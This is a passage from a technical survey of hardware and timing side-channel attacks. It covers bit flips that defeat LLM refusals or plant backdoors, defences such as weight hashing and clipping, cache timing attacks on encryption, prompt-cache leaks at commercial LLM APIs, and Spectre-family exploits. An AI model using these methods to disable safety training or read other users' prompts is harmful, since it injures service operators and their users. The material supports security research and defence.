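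An attacker can sometimes choose which bits to flip by using a close relative of the target model. When Coalson and colleagues applied flips chosen for an earlier stage of Tulu3-8B's training to the finished model, it gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests, compared with 87% for flips chosen on the finished model. Flips chosen for Vicuna-7B v1.5, a model built from Llama 2, worked 49% of the time on Llama2-7B.

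The flips had little effect on less closely related models. Flips chosen for one version of Vicuna raised the rate of harmful answers on the next version only from 18.2% to 19.5%. Between two sizes of Qwen2, the rate rose only from 13.8% to 16.4%. A company that trains its own model and keeps the weights secret is therefore well protected against this attack, unless someone steals the weights.

The attacker also has to place the right part of the model on the right weak cell. *ROBBIN* and *PrisonBreak* both did this on real machines, but only after mapping the weak cells in the specific memory they attacked. A cloud customer who can't choose a server or return to the same one would find this much harder.

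Someone who has a copy of the weights and only wants harmful answers has little reason to flip bits, because they can run the model on their own computer and change as many weights as they like. Bit flips are more useful for sabotaging somebody else's service. The clinic could install a carefully tested model, and its patients could still get answers from an altered version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. More safety training wouldn't prevent this, because its effects are stored in the same vulnerable memory. A separate filter on the model's answers could still block some harmful ones, unless the attacker had tampered with the filter too.

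### Checking the weights

The clinic can detect altered weights by comparing their cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from all of them, with a trusted value stored elsewhere. Changing even one bit gives a different hash, so this check would reveal any of the changes described here. Reloading the model from an intact file then removes them, because the flips affect only the copy in memory.

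Li and colleagues point out that owners usually run such checks periodically, so an attacker can flip a bit between two of them, and that frequent checks use up processor time and memory bandwidth. By a rough calculation, occasional checks take little GPU time. An A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so reading 16 gigabytes of weights takes about 21 milliseconds, plus the time needed to calculate the hash. Once a minute, the reading would take up less than 0.04% of the GPU's time. Checking before every word would take far more, because a language model typically reads all its weights for each word it produces, and the check would roughly double the amount of reading.

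Checking the weights every minute would still leave the attacker up to a minute to use a hidden trigger. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a clinic might need to recheck the weights before it releases a diagnosis.

Reloading the model also destroys evidence, so the clinic should save the contents of memory first. Roy and colleagues note that an investigator who inspects a fresh copy of the model will find nothing wrong.

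### Extra copies and safer memory

ECC is one form of redundancy, but Kamadan and colleagues defeated it in servers and GPUThor defeated it on a GPU. Keeping three full copies of the weights and taking a majority vote on each bit would be stronger, but a 16-gigabyte model would then need 48 gigabytes of memory and many more memory reads.

Another option is to map the weak cells and store the weights elsewhere. When Roy and colleagues did this on one module, ResNet-20's accuracy returned to 91%, and the trigger worked no better than on an unaltered model. The amount of memory this rules out varies by module. In their three modules, between 7% and 61% of the pages contained weak cells. Avoiding only the worst pages would leave more memory usable, but the team hasn't tested this against an attacker who adapts to it. The map could also miss cells that a new hammering pattern would flip.

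### Quantization, clipping and retraining

Quantization limits how much one flip can change a weight, but it doesn't reliably protect the model. *ROBBIN* planted its backdoor in 8-bit models using real memory, and *TFL* needed about as many flips with 8-bit weights as with bfloat16. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a backdoor in quantized image classifiers that needs one flip, works 98.9% of the time on average, and causes no measurable loss of accuracy.

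Quantization doesn't always prevent a collapse either. Guo and colleagues list an earlier attack of theirs, SBFA, that reduced the scores of the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B to zero on all three of their tests by flipping a single bit. They don't distinguish real flips from simulated ones in their comparison.

Weight clipping resets any weight that has left its layer's original range. In Coalson and colleagues' simulations on three models, it reduced harmful answers from 87% to 10%, about the normal rate. When the attacker used only flips that kept weights within the range, the rate rose to 70%. Clipping might work better against real flips on the A6000, because both of the cells used there changed the top exponent bit. That change multiplies most small weights by 65,536 and often takes them out of range.

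A defence that makes the model consider the user's intentions before answering cut the rate of harmful answers to 8%, but an attacker who planned for it raised the rate back to 89%. These results assume the attacker knows which defence is in use and can flip any suitable bit, so they show the most an attacker could achieve.

Retraining a model can make an attacker's knowledge of its weights out of date. Li and colleagues trained their four classifiers a little further, then tried an adapted version of OneFlip. On average, the trigger worked only 13% of the time on the ten-category photographs and 5% or less on the other three sets. Some combinations of flip and trigger still worked about 99% of the time, but an attacker without the new weights would have to find those combinations by trial and error. The owner has to pay for the extra training, keep the new weights secret and check that the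 model still works properly.

None of these defences covers the code that runs the model. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Frameflip, an attack that degrades models by flipping a bit in that code. They report that it evades all known defences because those defences work at the level of the model. A hash of the weights would also have missed GPUBreach's tampering with library code.

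## Reading secrets from the timing of shared caches

Comparing hashes would reveal a change to the clinic's model, but it would not detect a cache attack, which leaves the victim's data intact. The attacker reads only memory they are allowed to read and measures how long each read takes. The stranger in the opening section's example learned a diagnosis this way, and researchers have used the same idea to recover encryption keys.

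### How a table with two entries leaks a bit

In *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), Yarom and Falkner measured read times on an Intel desktop processor. Nearly every read from the nearest cache took 44 clock cycles, including the time spent measuring. Over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took less than 200. Reads from the larger cache that all the cores share should take 22 to 39 cycles longer than reads from the nearest one, so Yarom and Falkner treated anything under 120 cycles as a cache hit. The gap is wide enough that one measurement can usually distinguish a cache hit from a read from main memory.

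Blocks A and B from the example in the opening section can serve as a two-entry table. The clinic's program reads A when a secret bit is 0 and B when the bit is 1. Each entry is in its own cache line, the usual name for a 64-byte block in a cache.

Flush+Reload works if the stranger and the clinic share the physical memory that holds the table. Operating systems often keep a single copy of a library for every program that uses it, and some hypervisors merge identical pages from different virtual machines. The stranger can read this shared copy but can't change it. However, Intel processors let any program that can read a line remove it from all the caches. The stranger removes A and B, waits for the clinic's program to run, then times a read of each. The faster read shows which entry the clinic used.

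Prime+Probe, the method from the opening example, doesn't need shared memory. The stranger's own data fills the places in the cache that A and B need. Each group of places is called a set and might hold 12 lines. If the clinic's program uses A, the stranger's next read of A's set takes longer because one line is missing. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) reports that a hit in the shared cache takes about 40 cycles and a miss more than 150. Reading 12 lines therefore takes about 12 × 40 = 480 cycles if all are still there, and at least 11 × 40 + 150 = 590 if one is missing.

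| What the stranger times | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload: reading A | about 75 cycles | about 280 cycles |
| Flush+Reload: reading B | about 280 cycles | about 75 cycles |
| Prime+Probe: reading own 12 lines in A's set | 590 cycles or more | about 480 cycles |
| Prime+Probe: reading own 12 lines in B's set | about 480 cycles | 590 cycles or more |

Prime+Probe is less precise because any program that uses the same set can push out the attacker's data. *ZKCache* (2026) applies it to systems that prove facts about a machine-learning model without revealing the model, and lists other programs' memory traffic and the processor's prefetching among the sources of noise. Neither technique can distinguish between entries in the same 64-byte line, so if A and B shared a line, the two columns would be identical.

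### Recovering keys from a process and a virtual machine

Yarom and Falkner used Flush+Reload on GnuPG, a free encryption program. To sign a message with the RSA method, GnuPG raised a number to a secret power, working through the power's binary digits from left to right. For each digit it squared the running result, and if the digit was 1 it also multiplied by the original number. For a power of 13, which is 1101 in binary, the operations are:

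square, multiply → 1
square, multiply → 1
square → 0
square, multiply → 1

Anyone who sees the order of the operations can work out the secret. The attacking program checked the lines of GnuPG's code that did the squaring and multiplying every 2,500 cycles. A signature took about 18 milliseconds. Observing one signature revealed 98.7% of the secret bits on average when the two programs ran as processes on the same operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in two virtual machines that shared merged pages. Combining the observations from two signatures removed nearly all the remaining errors.

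The machines were otherwise idle, and Yarom and Falkner expected more errors on a busy machine. Cloud companies can also stop one customer from using Flush+Reload against another by not merging their memory pages.

Liu and colleagues got around that defence by using Prime+Probe between virtual machines that shared no memory. By then GnuPG had also changed its method to handle several digits at once, looking up one of eight precalculated numbers, and to use the same code for squaring and multiplying. The order of operations no longer revealed the secret, but the lookup used a larger table of the same kind as the one with A and B.

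The attack recovered the complete key for ElGamal, another encryption method, in all ten tests, five on a desktop computer and five on a server. Prime+Probe needed far more observations than Flush+Reload, because the attacker didn't know which cache sets held the eight numbers, and their location changed with every decryption. The desktop attack observed 33,600 exponentiations in 12 minutes and the server attack 79,900 in 27 minutes. An expert then spent about ten minutes on each key, correcting errors by hand.

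The victim in these tests decrypted the same file over and over, which helped the attacker. A real cloud server is noisier, and a customer's program may run there for only a few minutes. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) report in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that Amazon dismissed such attacks as impractical in its cloud security documentation. They tested this claim on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on demand.

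The older methods for preparing a Prime+Probe attack took 10 to 24 times as long there as on a quiet machine. At that rate, covering all 57,344 sets of the shared cache would have taken at least 14.6 hours. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 minutes. They then found the set to monitor by looking for accesses that repeated at the rhythm of the victim's calculation. Once on the same server as the victim, the attack took 19 seconds on average and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a nonce, a one-time secret number used to make a signature. An attacker who learns enough bits of these numbers can calculate the private key.

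The victim ran signing code with a known leak, so the experiment doesn't show that libraries that have removed such leaks are vulnerable. It does show that cloud customers can't rely on noise from other customers' activity to protect them. Cache attacks also affect GPUs. *SLAC* (2026) presents the first Prime+Probe attack between the processor and the GPU on chips that combine the two. The attack uses a cache that they share in Apple computers.

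### Constant-time programming

The table leaks because the program uses a secret to choose an address. Constant-time programming forbids this, and it also forbids using a secret to decide which instructions to run next. Constant-time programs also avoid instructions whose duration depends on the values they work on.

To choose between A and B, a constant-time program reads both entries every time. It then combines them using a mask, which is all 1s if the program wants A and all 0s if it wants B:

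result = (A AND mask) OR (B AND NOT mask)

If A is 1010 and B is 0110, a mask of 1111 gives 1010 OR 0000 = 1010, which is A. A mask of 0000 gives 0000 OR 0110 = 0110, which is B. The program runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses in both cases, so the stranger's measurements no longer depend on the secret.

In terms of noninterference, the observation *O* is the list of instructions the program runs and addresses it uses. Constant-time code makes this list the same for every secret. The total running time can still vary, for example because other programs are busy. The protection holds as long as secrets affect the chip's timing only through that list.

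This protection is practical for small pieces of encryption software. But a program that hides which of a million records it wants by reading all of them would be extremely slow, and Yarom and Falkner consider the overhead unreasonable for software outside encryption. Transient execution can also break this protection. *VellSSLH* (2026) explains that a wrongly predicted branch can let the processor skip a check and reach secret data.

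### How compilers put the leak back

Programmers usually write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates their code into the processor's instructions. The compiler may change how the program works as long as the results stay the same, but it doesn't have to preserve the timing. It can therefore replace the mask with a faster branch that depends on the secret.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens in practice. They compiled eight widely used encryption libraries for six types of processor, with many versions of the two main compilers, GCC and LLVM. They then ran each program with different keys and compared the instructions and addresses. Because they kept everything else fixed, any difference had to come from the key.

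Of the 5,716 programs that compiled successfully, 7.5% contained a branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% contained a memory access that did. These figures exclude leaks that the team traced to the original source code. In one library, the compiler introduced leaks even though the developers had mathematically verified that the source code was free of them.

The team didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each leak, and some may reveal only one bit or nothing useful. The leaks were also more common on less popular processors than on mainstream 64-bit x86 and Arm chips. But newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks, probably because they optimize more aggressively, so code that is safe today could start leaking after a compiler update. Switching off optimization reduced the number of leaks but didn't eliminate them.

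A better solution lets programmers tell the compiler which choices it must not change. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a command that does this. The security company had submitted the command to LLVM's developers, who were still reviewing it in December 2025.

### GoFetch and the prefetcher that reads data

Even correctly compiled code can leak if the processor turns secret data into addresses. Processors have long used prefetchers, circuits that load data into the cache before a program uses it. An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from the addresses the program has already used, which don't depend on secrets in constant-time code. Some newer prefetchers also check the data, and if a value in memory looks like an address, they load whatever is stored there.

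In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used such a prefetcher in Apple's M1 chip to steal keys from constant-time software. Suppose the victim's program takes an input *x* from the attacker and stores *s* XOR *x*, where *s* is a secret and each bit of the result is 1 where *s* and *x* differ. In a toy machine where only 1010 looks like an address, an attacker who suspects that *s* is 0011 sends 1001. If the guess is right, the program stores 0011 XOR 1001 = 1010, and the prefetcher loads the data at that address. If the guess is wrong, the stored value doesn't look like an address and the prefetcher loads nothing. The attacker uses Prime+Probe to find out whether the load happened.

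The program never uses the secret as an address, so it follows the rules of constant-time programming. The team recovered keys from four encryption programs, including Kyber and Dilithium, two methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack on Kyber took 59 minutes of measurements and five hours of calculation. The team could observe only 392 of the 512 numbers in the key and calculated the rest. The attack on Dilithium took ten hours of measurements and five of calculation, after the team had collected four billion signatures.

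The attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine and send it chosen inputs. OpenSSL, one of the affected projects, does not promise to prevent attacks from the same machine, and the developers of the Go language's encryption library rated the problem as low severity. These judgments are easier to accept for a personal laptop than for a server that strangers share.

Apple's M2 and M3 chips behaved similarly in tests. Intel's Raptor Lake processors also have a prefetcher of this kind, but it is more selective, and the GoFetch attack did not work on it. According to the GoFetch website, the team later found ways to leak information through Intel's prefetcher too.

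Programs can switch the prefetcher off on the M3 and on Raptor Lake while they handle secrets. A switch for the M1 and M2 became known in April 2024, but only the kernel can use it, and macOS didn't support this at the time. Developers can also run encryption on the M1's slower cores, which don't have the prefetcher, or disguise secret values with random numbers before storing them. All of these reduce performance or require changes to existing software. Chen and colleagues want manufacturers to guarantee that software can turn the prefetcher off. Heiser and colleagues asked for something similar in 2019.

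### Taking away the clock

Cache attacks need a clock precise enough to distinguish a hit from a miss, a difference of less than a tenth of a microsecond. One defence is to give untrusted programs only a coarse clock, but Yarom and Falkner pointed out in 2014 that an attacker can instead run a second program that does nothing but count, or use the arrival of network messages as ticks.

Browsers were an obvious place to try coarser clocks as a defence because they constantly run untrusted code. *Drive-by Key-Extraction Cache Attacks from Portable Code* (Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues, 2018) showed that a web page could take measurements fine enough to extract keys from other programs on the visitor's computer. Browser makers made their clocks coarser in response to Spectre, but they also began running different websites in separate processes.

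Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' scripts close to their users, puts thousands of customers in a single process to save time and memory. It restricts clocks further, letting a script's clock advance only when the script communicates with the outside. Scripts also can't start a second thread to use as a timer by counting.

Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, got around this by using a remote server as a clock. A script sent the server one message before the operation being measured and another afterwards, and the server recorded when each arrived. A server about 1,200 kilometres away could measure a delay of 0.5 milliseconds with a typical error of about 0.3 milliseconds.

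That is still far too coarse to see a single cache miss. Averaging helps, but slowly. If one measurement has a random error of σ, the average of *N* measurements has an error of σ/√*N*. To reduce this to the size of the difference *d*, the attacker needs

*N* = (σ ÷ *d*)²

With σ at 0.3 milliseconds and *d* at 0.0001 milliseconds, the formula gives nine million measurements for each bit. The team therefore increased *d* by making one secret bit decide whether a long series of later reads would hit or miss the cache. This raised *d* to about 0.4 milliseconds, for which the formula gives less than one measurement. Interruptions from the operating system limited how much delay a single series could add, so the team repeated the whole process and added up the delays. On the live service, where timing errors could reach a few milliseconds, 5 to 40 samples were enough to read a bit.

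The complete attack used Spectre to access another script's memory and leaked the data through the cache. It stole a login token from the team's own test script at up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16% accuracy. An earlier attack on the same service had leaked two bits per minute. At the new attack's top speed, stealing a 1,000-bit secret would take about 83 seconds, down from more than eight hours.

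Cloudflare, where some of the team work, found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. It responded to the attack by limiting what scripts could reach during transient execution, improving its detection of suspicious scripts, and using a processor feature to lock each customer's memory with a separate key, rather than by making the clock even coarser. Coarse clocks still slow attacks, which can matter if the secret changes often, but a service that lets scripts use the network can't stop them from finding out the time.

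### Prompt caches on language-model servers

Companies that offer language models over the internet have created a similar leak in software. A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates intermediate results for each one. In most chat models, those results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when two prompts begin with the same text, the server can save the results from the first and reuse them for the second. The second answer then starts sooner.

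The company's software manages this prompt cache, which is separate from the processor's caches. As in Flush+Reload, a fast response reveals that somebody has recently used the same data, but the leak doesn't depend on the physics of the hardware or require any circuit to misbehave. The company can fix it by changing its software. An attacker doesn't need to share a chip with the victim or run any code on the server.

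Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, which played the victim. They then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending, and measured how long the first token of the answer took to arrive. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which couldn't be in the cache.

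The team collected 250 response times of each kind and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time limit, the test compares the share of responses in each group that arrived within the limit, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 times in each group, that requires a gap of about 27 percentage points.

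The test detected caching at eight of the 17 companies. At seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers, so a stranger could detect another customer's prompt. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared their caches only within a customer's organization, as both companies' documentation said. The test missed the separate cache that DeepSeek kept for each user, because response times didn't reveal it.

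Individual responses were harder to classify than whole groups. The average precision was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect detection 1. It fell towards 0.5 for short prompts or short shared beginnings.

An attacker who already has a long document could therefore check whether someone had recently sent it to one of these services. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker would have to guess it one token at a time, and Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single additional token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess goes into the cache and makes the next response fast. The researchers warn that prompts built from a known template, with only a name or other personal detail to fill in, might be easier to attack.

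The timing also let the team infer which of two common designs OpenAI's search model used, a detail OpenAI hadn't published. Reusing the beginning of a prompt works only if later words don't affect the results for earlier ones, which is true of only one of the designs. This is a small disclosure compared with the attacks that recover parts of a model from power use or radio emissions.

Gu and colleagues reported the leak to the companies in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations. Giving every user a separate cache closes the leak between customers and should keep most of the cache's speed benefit, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A company could instead delay cached responses so that they take as long as uncached ones. Its customers would lose the faster responses, but the company would still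 save GPU time.

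## Meltdown, Spectre and their successors

Constant-time programs protect their secrets by never using them to choose a memory address. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public on 3 January 2018, get around this by making the processor use a secret as part of an address during work that it later discards. The attack on Cloudflare Workers in the previous section stole a login token this way.

### Running ahead of the program

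A core can run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it uses out-of-order execution, running later instructions as soon as their inputs are available and holding the results in a queue. The results become official, or retire, in the order the program specifies. If an instruction turns out to be illegal, the processor discards the results of all later instructions and raises an exception, which hands control to the kernel.

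Branches are harder, because the processor may reach one before it can determine which instruction comes next. For example, a program might continue if a number is below a limit and report an error otherwise, but the limit may still be on its way from memory. The branch predictor guesses the outcome from previous outcomes. The processor then saves a copy of its registers and continues down the predicted path. A correct guess saves hundreds of cycles. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores the registers and takes the other path.

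This restores the architectural state but not the cache, so memory that the discarded instructions fetched can stay cached. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a program that raised an exception just before an instruction to read page 84 of a 256-page array. Architecturally, the program never reached that instruction, but when the team then timed a read from every page, only page 84 was fast.

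Work that a processor discards can still change how long later reads take, and the attacks in the previous section use that difference to recover data. Processor designers had considered discarded work harmless because it can't change a program's results.

### Meltdown: a permission check that takes effect too late

In 2018, operating systems usually listed the kernel's memory in every process's page table and marked it as off-limits to the process. This made system calls faster, because the processor didn't have to switch tables. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of the table covered all of physical memory. Every process's table therefore included entries for every other process's data, and only the permission marking prevented the process from accessing that data.

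A Meltdown attack begins with the attacker's program reading a forbidden address. The processor fetches the data and checks the permission at the same time. It detects the violation but raises the exception only when the read is due to retire. Until then, later instructions can use the fetched data.

The attacker's next instruction uses that byte to choose one of 256 pages in the attacker's own memory, and reads from it. The exception then cancels both instructions and the byte disappears from the register, but the chosen page is still in the cache. If page 84 is the fastest to read, the forbidden byte was 84.

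The attack works only if the second instruction executes before the exception takes effect. Otherwise, the byte appears to be zero and the attacker has to try again. Checking the 256 pages takes most of the attack's time, so Lipp and colleagues sent one bit at a time instead of a whole byte, which needs only one timed read per bit. They reached 503 kilobytes per second.

Meltdown worked on Intel processors dating back to 2010, whatever the operating system. It exposed customers who shared a kernel, including those who used containers, which separate programs but run them on the same kernel. But the clinic and the stranger have separate virtual machines. In most such systems, the stranger's page tables don't list the clinic's memory, so Meltdown alone couldn't read it.

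### Spectre variant 1: a correct check that the processor runs past

Suppose the clinic runs a service that gives the department name for any room number from 0 to 15. It keeps a one-byte code for each room at addresses 100 to 115, and uses the code to choose an entry in a table of 256 names. Before it reads a code, it checks that the room number is below 16. Address 130 holds 7, the first byte of an encryption key.

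The stranger sends many valid room numbers, so the predictor starts predicting that the check will pass. Then the stranger asks for room 30. If the limit of 16 isn't in the cache, the processor has to wait for it and meanwhile guesses that 30 will pass. It reads address 100 + 30 = 130, gets 7, and fetches entry 7 of the table. When the limit arrives, the processor discards this work and the service correctly reports an error. But entry 7 is now in the cache, and the stranger can find it by timing. Repeating the attack with room 31 would reveal the next byte of the key.

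The service contains no bug, and the processor breaks no permission rule, because the service may read its own key. In Meltdown, by contrast, the attacker's instructions read memory that the page table forbids, and the chip enforces the ban too late. Spectre makes correct code read memory that its page table permits, but at a moment when the code's own logic would not have allowed the read. A processor that enforced every permission immediately would stop Meltdown but not Spectre.

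In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues read memory at about 10 kilobytes per second with unoptimized code on an Intel laptop. The attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read, which shows how far ahead a processor can run. They also confirmed the weakness on AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

A web page could use the same method. Browsers use checks much like the clinic's to confine each script to its own data. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script that bypassed such a check in Chrome and read the browser process's private memory, which at the time could include data from other websites.

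### Variant 2: teaching the processor a false destination

An ordinary branch has two possible destinations, but an indirect branch can have many because it takes its destination from a register or from memory. The predictor stores recent destinations in a table called the branch target buffer and, to save space, looks up each branch by only part of its address.

Suppose a processor looks up its predictions using only the last two digits of a branch's address. A branch at address 1142 in the stranger's program and one at 7342 in the clinic's program then share an entry. If the stranger's branch repeatedly jumps to address 5000, the processor will predict 5000 for the clinic's branch too, and will briefly run whatever the clinic's program has at that address.

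The stranger picks an address where the clinic's program contains a gadget, a short series of instructions that happens to read a secret and then use it to choose another address. The clinic's program might never run those instructions in that context. The attack works even if the program has no bounds check to exploit, and large programs contain many possible gadgets. Even a very simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared library code, and Kocher and colleagues found a usable gadget there.

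On the processors the team tested, the predictor didn't record which process had trained it. Even jumps to addresses where the attacker had no code could train it. Training carried over between two programs on the same core, but the team didn't see it carry over between cores.

### The repairs and what they cost

The main fix for Meltdown was to give the kernel its own page table. Operating systems based this fix on *KAISER*, an existing design for hiding the kernel's location from attackers. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that Meltdown has nothing to read once the kernel is removed from each process's page table. A few kernel pages have to stay there, however, so Lipp and colleagues said only that KAISER prevented the attack "to a large extent".

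The processor now has to switch tables at every system call. Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer who worked on the Linux version, put the typical slowdown at 5% and the worst at about 30%, in a network test with very frequent system calls. Intel later corrected the late check in its hardware, so newer processors don't need separate tables for this purpose.

Separate tables do not protect against Spectre. For variant 1, a programmer or compiler can follow a check with a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check's result before continuing. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of about 300% when compilers protect every branch this way, so a program takes about four times as long.

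A faster method, speculative load hardening, lets the processor continue but removes the secret. The program computes whether the check passed and uses the result to set a mask. After a wrong guess, the mask is all 0s, so the clinic's 7 would become 0 before it could affect the cache. Fully protecting every branch still adds about 150% to running time. Programmers can reduce this by protecting only the dangerous branches, if they can find them all.

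Variant 4 needs another defence because it exploits a different guess. The processor guesses that it can read a value before an earlier write to the same place has finished, and so gets old data that the write should have erased. Software can't detect this guess but can stop the processor from making it, which slowed programs by up to 56% in Davoli and colleagues' tests.

Google engineers devised retpolines to defend against variant 2. A retpoline replaces an indirect branch with a return, the instruction that ends a function. Processors normally predict returns from a separate record. The retpoline points that record at a harmless loop, so a wrong prediction runs nothing useful to an attacker. Google reported a negligible effect on performance. But in 2022 the Retbleed attack showed that some processors also predicted returns from the shared table. In the researchers' tests, the repair slowed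 AMD processors by 14% and Intel ones by 39%.

Processors also gained an instruction, the indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB), to flush the predictor between programs that don't trust each other. But Wikner (2024) found in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that two Intel core designs kept some predictions for returns after a flush, because of an error in their microcode, the processor's internal software. Wikner used the leftover predictions to attack one process from another.

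Browsers responded with site isolation, which puts each website in its own process. A script that runs past its checks can then read only its own site's data. Google reported in 2018 that this raised Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%. Cloudflare Workers doesn't give each customer a separate process, so it must rely on other defences, which Cloudflare reassessed in 2024 and 2025 (Cloudflare, 2026).

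### Foreshadow returns in the public cloud

Foreshadow, from 2018, resembles Meltdown but exploits a different failure in Intel chips. An operating system can mark a page table entry as not present, for example because it has moved the page to disk. A read through such an entry raises an exception, but affected processors first use the physical address still written there and pass on any matching data in the nearest cache, the L1. The wider flaw is called L1 terminal fault, or L1TF.

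This is especially serious for virtual machines. The stranger's kernel can write anything in its own page tables, and the processor doesn't check the hypervisor's second table for an entry marked empty. The stranger could then read any data in the core's nearest cache, including the clinic's. The flaw remained in the chips, but cloud companies responded by emptying that cache before resuming a customer's virtual machine and by not running two customers on one core at once.

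In 2025 a team at VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, got past these measures with L1TF Reloaded, which combines the old flaw with half of a Spectre gadget. A complete gadget reads a secret and then leaves a trace that depends on it. A half gadget only reads the secret, so developers had considered it fairly harmless and often left it in place. But reading a secret also puts it in the cache, where L1TF can reach it. The attacker's virtual machine makes the hypervisor read the secret on one thread of a hyperthreaded core, and reads the cache from the other thread before anything empties it.

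On Google Cloud, the attack identified other customers on the same machine, listed their programs and stole a web server's encryption key. VUSec says the whole process takes hours but does not give a rate in bytes. This is strong evidence that such attacks can work outside laboratories, though it applies to older processors. Amazon said its customers' data was not at risk because its hypervisor's page tables do not include their memory. This leaves the attacker less to read, as separate kernel page tables do.

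### New ways to mislead the predictor

Intel's longer-term defense against variant 2 separated predictions by privilege, so that an ordinary program could no longer train the predictor for the kernel. In May 2025, Training Solo got around this separation by having the kernel itself do the training. The attacker gets the kernel to run branches that leave misleading predictions, then another branch that uses them. On recent Intel processors, the attack read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second.

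*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, 2025), published the same month by a team at ETH Zürich, describes a direct attack on the separation that exploits a race condition in it. The predictor records a branch slightly after the program has run it. If the program enters the kernel in that interval, the processor can record the program's prediction as the kernel's. SciTechDaily reports that Wikner, while studying Intel's fixes for Retbleed, first noticed an odd signal from the cache that appeared whether the fixes were on or off.

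The ETH team could read about 5,000 bytes per second. The Hacker News quotes team member Kaveh Razavi as saying that the flaw affects all Intel processors. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode, which slowed one processor by up to 2.7% in the team's tests.

VMScape, from September 2025, lets a virtual machine read the memory of the part of the hypervisor that imitates disks and network cards. Processors already kept a program's predictions apart from the kernel's, and a virtual machine's apart from the host kernel's. But this part of the hypervisor often runs as an ordinary program on the host, and a virtual machine could still train the predictor for that program. The attack read 32 bytes per second on an AMD processor, enough to find and steal a disk encryption key. Linux now flushes the predictor before returning to that program.

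According to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*, earlier research on attacks of this kind often assumed that the attacker had already installed software on the host. With VMScape, the attacker needs only a rented virtual machine.

Flushing the predictor immediately before use can fail too. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT noticed that a small gap always remains between the flush and the prediction it protects. As MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* describes, they set timers so that the processor would stop to handle a routine interruption inside that gap. Handling the interruption put unwanted predictions back in the predictor. On AMD processors the gap is only two instructions wide, so they slowed the processor down at that point to make the interruption land inside it.

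This attack, TONTOU, read about five bytes per second and copied a Linux system's password file in half of the attempts. A second flush after each interruption should work as a defense on AMD processors. On Intel processors it could make the attack more reliable, because the attack depends on interruptions leaving the predictor in a consistent state, which a flush would ensure. AMD has released a patch.

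### AMD's leaks and the tool that found them

Researchers found most of these flaws by hand. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, built a tool that searches for them automatically. It generates random programs that cross a boundary, for example from a virtual machine to its hypervisor, and runs each one several times with different secrets on the victim's side. Then it compares the traces the runs leave in the cache. If they differ in a way that a model of known leaks doesn't predict, the processor has leaked information in a new way.

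This tests noninterference in practice, assuming the attacker can also observe the cache. The team tested three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total. The tool rediscovered every known type of leak that could appear in its set-up, including Meltdown and Foreshadow, and raised only two false alarms. It also found four new leaks.

One attack leaked cached data from one virtual machine to another, and another let an ordinary program read values that the kernel had recently stored. The other two involved privileged instructions that AMD processors ran speculatively for ordinary programs. AMD learned of the results in June 2024 and published them in July 2025 as transient scheduler attacks. The name refers to the scheduler, the circuit that decides when instructions can run. The scheduler sometimes treats a read as finished when it isn't, so later instructions briefly work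 with leftover data, which affects their timing.

In three months of machine time, the tool found leakage that AMD's own checks had missed. It searched for leaks rather than trying to steal a particular secret, so its results don't show how many bytes per second an attacker could obtain. Random testing also can't prove that there are no other leaks.

### LoongLeak, which needs no speculation

LoongLeak, published in August 2026, lets an ordinary program on two Chinese processors, Loongson's 3A5000 and 3A6000, read data from other programs, the kernel, the hypervisor and other virtual machines. It resembles the attacks in this family, and TechWeb's report on Loongson's response, *龙芯中科发布安全声明* (2026), calls it a side-channel vulnerability, but its mechanism is different.

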